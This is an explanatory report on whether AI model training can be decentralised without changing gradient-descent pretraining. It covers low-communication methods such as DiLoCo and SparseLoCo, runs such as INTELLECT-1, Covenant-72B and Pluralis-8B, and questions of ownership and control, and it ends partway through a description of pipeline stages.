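# Whether current AI technology can be decentralised without changing its basic training method

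## The question and the background it needs

Decentralised AI training means building one AI model on computers that belong to many independent people or organisations, usually over the internet. Each leading AI model instead comes from one company, which gathers the chips, the text and the engineers, trains the model, and then decides whether to sell access to it or publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which more than 100 independent experts worked, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

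This concentration might follow from the training method itself, in which case neither goodwill nor clever engineering would remove it. Or it might result from the networks, hardware and business arrangements that companies use now. The answer depends partly on what "decentralised" means, because spreading out the computation does not necessarily spread out control. A company can train a model across several distant data centres and still make every decision about it, and hundreds of strangers can lend their machines to a training run without having any say in it.

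### How training works

A language model is a large neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and anyone who has all of them can run the model. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

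Pretraining, the first learning stage, repeats a short cycle. The network receives a batch of text and produces its probabilities for each next token. A program compares them with the token that really follows and computes an error, normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of one in four yields an error of about 1.39; one in two yields 0.69. The program then works backwards through the network to find out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average error, and by how much. This list is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

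$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. The network learns grammar and geography because they help to predict text, and nobody programs them in.

Covenant-72B, a model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet with outside participants, illustrates the scale of a training run. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 72 billion weights and a corpus of about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text. At each step a participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 393,000 in total, and then changed the weights once. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token,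 which gives roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for this run.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore fine-tune it with more gradient descent on a far smaller set of chosen examples (14.8 billion tokens for Covenant-72B). Most then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the weights shift towards the answers that scored well. *OLMo 2 32B*, the Allen Institute for AI's account of its openly documented model, assigns over 90 per cent of the training budget to the base model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to the later stages and to extra computation at the time of use, so evidence about pretraining alone is no longer enough to show whether a competitive model can be trained on scattered machines.

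### What counts as changing the method

The basic training method is to fit one neural network by gradient descent to predict the next token in a pooled text corpus, then refine it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The single network and pooled corpus matter for decentralisation because every contribution ends up in the same set of parameters.

Even the most centralised run has to divide this work, because no single chip could finish it. In data parallelism every node (one participant's machine, or group of machines) holds the whole model and works on different text. The division costs nothing in accuracy, since the gradient for a large batch is simply the average of the gradients for its $N$ equal parts:

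$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

In data parallelism, the nodes exchange gradients, average them and all make the same update. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the network's layers and passes its intermediate results on to the next. Data centres combine these techniques with others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta combined four techniques to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips.

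This arithmetic is the same whoever owns the nodes, but it requires them to exchange data constantly. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single full exchange of gradients for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a home internet connection, whereas a data centre completes a whole training step in under a second. Projects that train over the internet therefore have to change something about how they train, and some change more than others.

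The mildest change is to synchronise less often, where synchronisation is the exchange that brings the nodes' copies of the weights back into agreement. Participants in Covenant-72B each took 30 steps between exchanges. If they had taken one step of plain gradient descent, averaging their weights would have given exactly the same result as averaging their gradients. Over 30 steps the results differ, because from the second step onwards each participant computes gradients for a slightly different model. The network, the objective and the pooled corpus stay the same, so this is still the basic method on a new schedule. Only experiments can show whether that schedule harms the model.

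Training parts of a model separately and joining them later is a bigger change. One design that could be split this way is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers usually train the router and experts together. If different groups trained different experts on their own data, each group would still use gradient descent to train for token prediction, but no single network would have been trained on all the data. Whether this counts as the same method is a matter of degree.

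A system that learns in an entirely different way has clearly changed the basic training method. It might, for example, keep some of its sources outside the network and look them up whenever a user asks a question, instead of training them into shared weights.

### Four senses of "centralised"

Writers on AI use "decentralised" for arrangements that have little in common. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. It classes xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one site by one party, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites by one party. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the start-up Prime Intellect, was trained at many sites by many parties. *Beyond A Single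 AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralisation. Both schemes separate where the machines are from who owns them. Who ends up holding the weights and who makes the decisions also need to be treated as separate questions.

Location matters mostly to engineers and electricity suppliers. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, according to Kryś and colleagues, and companies find it easier to get that much power at several sites than at one. Spreading machines across sites can even entrench the leading companies by removing a limit on their growth.

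Ownership of the machines has spread much further in some recent runs. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights from the research company Pluralis. Such runs are permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the rules may join without individual approval. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report on Covenant-72B, invites anyone in the world to take part, but says a competitive participant needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips or their equivalent.

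The two runs differ in who holds the weights. Each participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy, and Covenant AI published the finished model under an open licence. Pluralis cut its network into seven stages and gave each contributing machine only one, so that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" (Avraham and colleagues). Services that Pluralis hosts do save checkpoints of the run, so it is less clear whether this holds for the company itself than for its contributors. Pluralis intends to go further. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for training and running a model that no participant can ever obtain in full. Scattered ownership of machines is evidently compatible with either everyone or no one having the model.

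Decision-making is the hardest part of training to decentralise. An operator, the organisation that designs and launches a run and can alter it, chooses the network, the data and the rules of entry before anyone contributes. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where copies of the model synchronise through one server, from operational centralisation, where one body assigns work and monitors the nodes. In mid-2025 they knew of no training system that had fully avoided both. In Pluralis-8B, a single service called the Authorizer checked each new machine's software, assigned it to a stage and controlled how fast machines could enter. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control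 while only appearing to share governance. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), which takes its title from Dare's statement, reports that Steeves responded without addressing the accusations.

An older scheme comes from blockchains. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, asked separately whether a system's physical architecture, its logical data model and its power structure were centralised. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, keeps only the sense that concerns power, on the ground that computer science already has better words for the others. The logical sense is still useful for AI training, because the basic method produces a single set of weights on which all copies must agree, however many machines take part. It is far less obvious that the machines must therefore be in one building, or that one company must make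 the decisions.

### What a contributor might keep

A contributor is anyone who supplies computing power or data to a model that they do not own outright. Contributors might want several kinds of control, so this report uses "contributor agency" to mean five abilities: to withdraw a contribution, to limit its uses, to share in its value, to have a say in the training run, and to leave with a copy of the model.

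Withdrawing a contribution fully means having its influence removed from the model, as well as ceasing to contribute. The Pluralis-8B training run continued through 607 departures, but whatever the departing machines had added to the weights stayed there. Contributors could also limit how their contributions are used while they remain in the model. A hospital, for example, might agree to let its records help answer questions from doctors but not from an insurer. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* defines this kind of control for both suppliers and users. Those who supply data, computing power or talent control which predictions draw on them and by how much, and users control which suppliers each prediction relies on.

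A share in value can be a payment for work done, as on Bittensor, or part-ownership that pays out when people use the model. A say in the run covers decisions such as which data to use, whether to change the rules and when to stop. A contributor who leaves with a copy can keep using the model without anyone's permission, even after a dispute with the operator.

No design can offer all five in full, because some of them conflict. In the manifesto *A Third Path*, Pluralis's founder, Long (2025), argues that volunteers will never supply enough computation for the most advanced models, so participants must be able to profit. If anyone could copy the weights, a competitor could serve the same model more cheaply and the trainers would lose their income. Contributors therefore receive a share of the model but may not have a copy. Open release makes the opposite trade-off. Covenant-72B is available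 to everyone, including people who contributed nothing, and once copies circulate, data suppliers cannot restrict how they are used.

### Three answers

The oldest answer to whether AI can be decentralised is that returns to scale prevent it. Larger models trained with more computation perform better, so whoever can concentrate the most computation has the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that high fixed costs also favour concentration, since training is expensive and each further query is cheap. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) goes furthest, describing monopoly as "a property of the production technology itself". Its argument depends more on data than on chips. A widely used model generates feedback that improves it, and once this effect outpaces the rate at which data loses its value, the industry tips towards a natural monopoly.

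People who regret the centralisation of AI often accept much of the argument that the technology leads to it. The software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske, in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, grants that centralised models may be unavoidable but wants to keep people's personal data from the models' owners. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons but concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), expects data centres to keep getting larger but thinks that who controls them remains a choice for people, institutions and legislators.

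Pluralis and Covenant AI see the obstacle to decentralised training as an engineering problem that is already being solved. Avraham and colleagues argue that training is concentrated because its software requires very fast links, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware under one owner, which only a purpose-built cluster provides. They say that software without these requirements would let universities, small firms and private owners of graphics cards train models together. Lidin and colleagues likewise attribute the cost of current clusters to communication at every training step, and they present their own run as proof that open participation works at scale. Neither company proposes to give up gradient descent or the single network. Their ambitions extend beyond computation, though, and Pluralis speaks of models "owned by the collective".

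OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds privacy software, accepts that computation can be spread but doubts that this returns any control to contributors. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* describes a problem it calls use bundling, in which the owner of a data set must help with every prediction a model will ever make, or with none. The paper traces this to two operations central to current training, copying data and adding contributions together. Combined, they prevent attribution, which means working out how much a given contribution affected the model or one of its answers. OpenMined argues that publishing the weights does not help, because it gives the same unilateral power to more people. It also argues that federated learning, in which data stay with their owner and only updates to the model travel, protects privacy but does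 not let an institution choose which predictions to support. It proposes changing the method so that shared weights hold common knowledge, such as grammar, and separate parts hold source-specific knowledge that each owner can switch on or off. OpenMined concedes that three of its assumptions still need empirical validation, the first being that neural networks can separate the two kinds of knowledge.

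## Training in many places with rare synchronisation

Ordinary data parallelism confines pretraining to a data centre because nodes must exchange gradients after every batch, and over the internet those exchanges take so long that chip speed hardly matters.

### Why frequent exchange needs a cluster

A worked example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review based on more than 100 papers, gives an idea of the delay. It concerns DeepSeek-V3, an openly published Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a node has to send a gradient with 671 billion entries and receive the average of all the nodes' gradients, which is just as long. At 32 bits per entry and 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a household,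 one exchange takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over eight days. Doing this 235,000 times takes more than 5,000 years.

Adding nodes would not shorten the wait. The arithmetic for each batch would finish sooner, but every node would still have to send and receive the whole gradient. A lower-precision number format would not be enough either, because at 16 bits per entry the wait would still be more than 2,500 years.

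The same model is practical to train in a cluster. NVIDIA describes pretraining it on racks of 72 chips, where each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second link to the other racks, over 13,000 times as fast as the household connection. Because the 72 chips divide up the gradient, a rack could in principle move those 43 trillion bits in under a second. Links between chips in the same rack are even faster, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip.

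The waiting time is the product of how often the nodes exchange data, how many numbers they send each time, and how many bits each number takes, and researchers have reduced all three.

### DiLoCo

The largest single saving comes from exchanging less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. The underlying idea is decades old and federated learning also relies on it, but DiLoCo adapted it to pretraining language models. One round goes as follows:

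1. Every node starts with the same weights, $w$.
2. Each node trains its own copy for $H$ steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. These inner steps normally use AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights, $w_i$, from the starting weights. The difference, $\Delta_i = w - w_i$, records how far the node has moved and in which direction.
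4. The nodes average their differences, use the average to update the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

The update in the last step treats the average difference as if it were a gradient, and adds momentum:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i, \qquad m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar\Delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(\bar\Delta + \beta m)$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $\alpha$ is a second learning rate, used only in this outer step. The momentum $m$ is a fading sum of earlier averages, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it fades. Momentum keeps the model moving in directions that successive rounds share. Without momentum, and with $\alpha = 1$, the procedure would be the same as averaging the nodes' weights.

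Momentum makes a noticeable difference. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 512 million weights on eight nodes that synchronised every 15 steps. Its final error, which engineers call the loss, was 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without. The average difference is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for treating it as one rests on experiments rather than theory.

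Douillard and his colleagues found in 2023 that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. For DeepSeek-V3, this would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At eight days each over a household connection, those exchanges would still take more than ten years, so rare synchronisation is not enough for a model of that size.

### The price of adding nodes

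DiLoCo produces a slightly different model from data parallelism, and the difference grows with the number of nodes. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google measured this difference in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight nodes, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. Models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, and DiLoCo nodes synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss on unseen text differed from data parallelism's for four of the sizes. A positive number means that DiLoCo did worse.

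| Weights | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

On a single node, DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism at every model size. Since a single node has no other nodes to exchange updates with, the gain must come from the outer momentum. The penalty for using more nodes also shrank steadily as the models grew. Charles and colleagues fitted formulas to these results and used them to choose the settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo again reached a lower loss than data parallelism, while communicating over 100 times less. However, their prediction of an advantage at this scale was for two nodes, so it is weak evidence for how DiLoCo would perform on dozens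 or thousands.

Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up a one per cent difference takes considerably more computation. In the same experiments, data-parallel training of the 2.4-billion-weight model took about 3.4 times as much computation as the 1.3-billion-weight model and lowered the loss by 0.134. Going from one DiLoCo node to eight raised the larger model's loss by 0.034, a quarter of that improvement. This is equivalent to needing about 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues similarly, estimating that moving from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the computation by about 1.5.

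Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes, where it expects a run to need about six times as many FLOP as a centralised one for the same performance. The figure matches a simple rule in which every eightfold increase in the number of nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5. Ten thousand is 8 to the power of 4.43, so the cost is

$$1.5^{4.43} \approx 6.0$$

Epoch AI itself calls this estimate naive. The experiments stopped at eight nodes, less than a thousandth of 10,000, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. At six of the seven model sizes, each doubling of the number of nodes raised the loss by more than the previous doubling had. If that continued, a constant factor for each eightfold increase would be too optimistic. But the estimate could also be too pessimistic, because the penalty was much smaller for large models than for small ones, and a run with 10,000 nodes would presumably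 train a very large model. Most actual runs have involved far fewer nodes, and for 20 nodes the same rule gives a factor of about 1.8.

The method has also improved since those experiments. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, observed that different nodes' updates point in nearly perpendicular directions. Averaging $N$ perpendicular updates of equal length gives a result shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so with 16 nodes the combined update is only a quarter as long as each node's own. They therefore average the lengths and directions separately and multiply the results, which keeps the update at full length however many nodes take part. This made little consistent difference with eight nodes but improved the model drastically with 16. Some of the penalty in the table may therefore come from how the nodes' updates were combined,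 which engineers can correct, and some may be unavoidable.

### Shrinking the messages

Each exchange in DiLoCo still involves one number for every weight, so the next step is to make the message smaller. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the message to a quarter, and going to 4 cuts it to an eighth. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. A common version, top-k, sends only the $k$ largest changes. Both methods lose information, but error feedback recovers much of it by having each node record what it did not send and add this to its next message.

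Sarfi and colleagues, two of whom work at Covenant AI, combined all three with DiLoCo in a method they call SparseLoCo. After its local steps, node $i$ computes its difference $\Delta_i$ as before, and then

$$u_i = \beta e_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \hat\Delta_i = Q(\text{Top-}k(u_i)), \qquad e_i \leftarrow u_i - \hat\Delta_i$$

The node first adds its new difference to $e_i$, the leftovers from earlier rounds, which fade by the factor $\beta$ (0.95 in their experiments). It selects the largest entries of the sum, rounds them with the quantiser $Q$, and sends the result, $\hat\Delta_i$. Whatever remains becomes the new leftovers. All nodes then make the same update:

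$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\Delta_i$$

Suppose that one weight changes by 0.3 in every round, and the node sends only changes above 0.8. In the first round it sends nothing. In the second, the accumulated change is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, which is still too small. In the third, it reaches about 0.86 and the node sends it. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent late, while changes that reverse from round to round largely cancel out.

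This record of leftovers resembles momentum, since both are fading sums of past differences. Sarfi and colleagues tested this by giving each DiLoCo node its own momentum and deleting its largest entries after each round, much as sending entries removes them from the record. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo. They concluded that error feedback could replace outer momentum, and SparseLoCo drops the separate momentum term. Combining ordinary top-k compression with DiLoCo's momentum had given poor results.

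The table below compares the methods on a model with 512 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight nodes. DeMo, a rival method from the company Nous Research, sends compressed updates at every step. The percentages are the share of values each node sends, and the total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | Message size | Total sent by each node | Final loss |
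|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At the higher of the two densities, SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending almost 900 times less data. At the lower density it sent even less, but the model was noticeably worse. Sarfi and colleagues also report that SparseLoCo kept its advantage over DiLoCo in models of up to 2 billion weights and with more nodes. At Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that quantising messages to 4 bits did no harm to their own system, but 2 bits or fewer made the model unacceptably worse. Error feedback may explain why Sarfi and colleagues could use fewer than 4 bits.

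Covenant-72B, the largest run to use SparseLoCo, kept about 1.6 per cent of the values, and Lidin and colleagues report that this made each message over 146 times smaller. The figure follows from a single block of the model. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, and in each block every node keeps the 64 largest changes. For each of these it sends a 2-bit value and a 12-bit address, because 12 bits are just enough to distinguish 4,096 positions ($2^{12} = 4{,}096$). Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, so the saving is

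$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (12 + 2)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

Addresses make up most of the remaining message. An ideal code would need only about 7.4 bits per address, which would raise the saving to almost 220-fold, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit took too much extra work. The saving achieved is 73-fold when compared with the 16-bit values that data centres often use to exchange gradients. Since nodes also communicated only once every 30 steps, each uploaded around 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient after each step.

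The saving on downloads is smaller. When nodes exchange complete lists of numbers, they can add the lists together along the way, and each node receives a single average. Sparse messages from different nodes cover different positions in the list, so in Covenant-72B every node downloaded every other node's message. Each node's download therefore grew with the number of nodes, which makes this arrangement suitable for a few dozen large participants but awkward for thousands of small ones.

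### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was one of the first large tests of these ideas outside a single company. It used only the two simplest ways to reduce traffic. Nodes took 100 steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic about 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step. The run trained a 10-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 nodes with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips each. Prime Intellect approved the participants in advance.

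Each round consisted of about 38 minutes of computing and, according to Lidin and colleagues, 8.3 minutes of synchronisation at the peak, so the chips were computing about 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI converted the developers' published results to its own capability index and placed INTELLECT-1 around the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of computation at about the same time. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that rare synchronisation reduces quality only modestly, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in size, data and purpose.

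Epoch AI also used the run to estimate how large a run the same connections could support. A model with eight times as many weights produces messages eight times as long, but it takes 64 times as much computation to train, under the usual rule that training text should grow in proportion to the model. Communication therefore becomes a smaller part of the job as models grow. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, in 4 bits instead of 8, would offset the longer messages and make a 64 times larger run possible without faster connections.

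A further gain would come from exchanging weights while the chips go on computing. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the weights into groups and synchronising each group at a different time. In INTELLECT-1 the nodes computed for 38 minutes and, by Epoch AI's figure, communicated for 7, so at first sight the model could grow about fivefold before communication held up the computing. But a larger model would also need a larger cluster, which would get through each round faster and leave less time for communication. Epoch AI estimates that a model $n$ times larger would have its computing time per round cut by a factor of $n^{0.7}$. The limit is therefore where

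$$\frac{38}{n^{0.7}} = 7n$$

which gives $n \approx 2.7$. From this Epoch AI allows for a model about twice the size and four times as much computation. It concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be the limiting factor soon, while noting that nobody has yet combined all these techniques at large scale.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B showed that the heavier compression also works on a much larger model. Each participant ran a server that split the model across B200 chips connected by fast links, as in a data centre. Participants uploaded their compressed differences to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare and downloaded everyone else's from there. A validator scored the submissions in each round and admitted at most 20. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

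Fewer peers joined than the schedule had assumed, so the run needed more steps to reach its target number of tokens. Covenant AI held the learning rate level for 13,500 steps in the middle of training to accommodate the extra steps. Later, after about 110,000 steps, progress began to stall, and the team reduced the outer learning rate $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The run ended with a short phase of 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including code and mathematics.

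A round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size. It is unclear how fast a connection this required. Lidin and colleagues state that no peer exceeded 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, and Mb/s normally means megabits per second. But a compressed message for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the messages of 19 other peers at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Megabytes per second would fit the reported 70 seconds much better. In that case the download limit was about 4 gigabits per second, which is fast for a business connection and far beyond what most households have.

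Lidin and colleagues compared the finished base model with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, LLaMA-2-70B from Meta and K2, a 65-billion-weight model from the open research project LLM360. They also tested INTELLECT-1. The scores below are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
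|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
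| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and it was never far behind. It also clearly beat earlier models trained on scattered machines. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model trained with DeMo, did worst of these. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

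Results after fine-tuning were similarly mixed. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 19.1 for K2's chat version and 10.7 for LLaMA-2's. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 63.9 per cent, below K2's 79.0 but above LLaMA-2's 52.2.

Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in data, tokenisers, training recipes and number of tokens. They suspect that these differences, rather than the scattered infrastructure, explain the lower scores. But the differences could also have hidden a loss of quality from scattering the work, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better-filtered text and newer training recipes can compensate for a good deal of inefficiency. The results are good evidence that about 20 independent machines can jointly train a sound model with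 72 billion weights, but they do not show how much better the same data and chips would have done in one building. Experiments that change only the synchronisation method can measure that difference, but they have used much smaller models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights.

### Google's run across four regions

The largest companies already spread their clusters over several sites to find enough power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, cooling and space can also be limits, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are building networks to connect such sites. Faster equipment cannot remove the delay of sending signals over long distances, so rare synchronisation is attractive even to a company with excellent connections.

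Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, is also designed to prevent one broken machine from stopping the whole run, which can happen in ordinary DiLoCo because every node waits for the slowest. Separate groups of chips, called learners, never wait for one another. Each trains on its own data and exchanges weights in the background with a central program, the syncer. The software divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps and the traffic is spread evenly over time. The syncer combines whatever arrives within a short grace period and counts updates more heavily from learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails drops out of the average, and when it recovers it copies the current state from another learner.

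*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same distances. Conventional synchronisation is badly suited to such connections, so this result does not mean that the four regions trained the model faster than one well-connected cluster would have.

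Several of the other figures come from simulations. One is that eight data centres would need only 0.84 gigabits per second between them, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Another is the share of time that chips spend on useful work when hardware keeps failing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues assumed that each chip fails once a year, so that a system of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo kept the chips doing useful work 88 per cent of the time. The fairer comparison is with the 58 per cent that the Decoupled DiLoCo paper gives for a version of data parallelism that can carry on with the remaining chips. Google's announcement instead uses 27 per cent, the figure for a basic version that has to stop whenever any chip fails.

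Google measured quality on models it actually trained, though on thousands of chips rather than millions. To imitate the failures of a much larger system, the researchers removed learners and reduced batch sizes to match the simulated record of breakdowns. Under these conditions, a 5-billion-weight model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, against 70.1 per cent for data parallelism without failures. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights also matched data parallelism. After further training to follow instructions, the Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about three points lower than data parallelism on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 5 to 12 points higher on GSM8K. However, Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention an experiment by Acker and colleagues (2025) in which a DiLoCo variant produced a worse base model than data parallelism, and later training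 did not correct this.

Two further experiments bear on whether a run can use whatever machines are available. In one, Google mixed two generations of its chips, and the slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest before the researchers added artificial variation. The chips were busy 84 per cent of the time when all learners waited for the slowest, and all the time with the grace period, which produced a model about as good. In the other, the researchers temporarily quadrupled the number of learners, as an operator might do with chips that stand idle at night. With total computation held constant, this cut training time by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for data parallelism.

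All of these machines belong to Google, which also runs the syncer, so ownership and control stayed as centralised as before.

With all of these methods, each node must still hold the entire model. At 32 bits per weight, one copy of a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up 288 gigabytes. Training also requires storing the gradient, the two running averages that AdamW keeps, and the leftovers for error feedback, each with one number per weight. Even on servers with eight B200 chips, Covenant AI had to move the running averages and the leftovers in and out of the chips' memory in each round to make them fit. Consumer graphics cards have a few tens of gigabytes of memory at most.

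## Splitting one model among many machines

A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the full training state (weights, gradient and running averages) of a model with about 1.5 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight. In data parallelism, the smallest participant's memory therefore limits the size of the model, however many participants join.

Pipeline parallelism removes this limit by giving each node only a few of the network's layers, but it makes the nodes depend on one another far more. A data-parallel node can train alone for 30 or 100 steps before it contacts the others, whereas a pipeline node can't finish even one passage of text by itself. The intermediate results have to pass through every group of layers in turn, and a gradient has to come back through them in reverse order. Synchronising less often doesn't reduce this traffic, so engineers have to shrink the messages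 or send them while the chips are busy with other text.

### One passage through seven stages

Agora, which Pluralis built for this purpose, split the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages. The first stage held six layers and the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The next five held four layers each, and the last held six layers and the final calculation that produces probabilities. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone. Contributors could serve the five middle stages, where Pluralis also ran four machines per stage.

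Avraham and colleagues call a machine that holds one stage a worker. Each stage had between 8 and 16 workers with copies of the same layers. Separate programs called trainers, which hold no weights and need no graphics card, send the text through them. One passage travels as follows:

1. A trainer takes a passage of 4,096 tokens, looks up which first-stage workers are online, and sends the passage to the one with the least work for its speed.
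2. The worker runs the passage through its layers and returns the results, or activations, which are 5,120 numbers for every token.
3. The trainer passes the activations to a worker in the second stage, then the third, and so on. It keeps a copy of what it sent to each.
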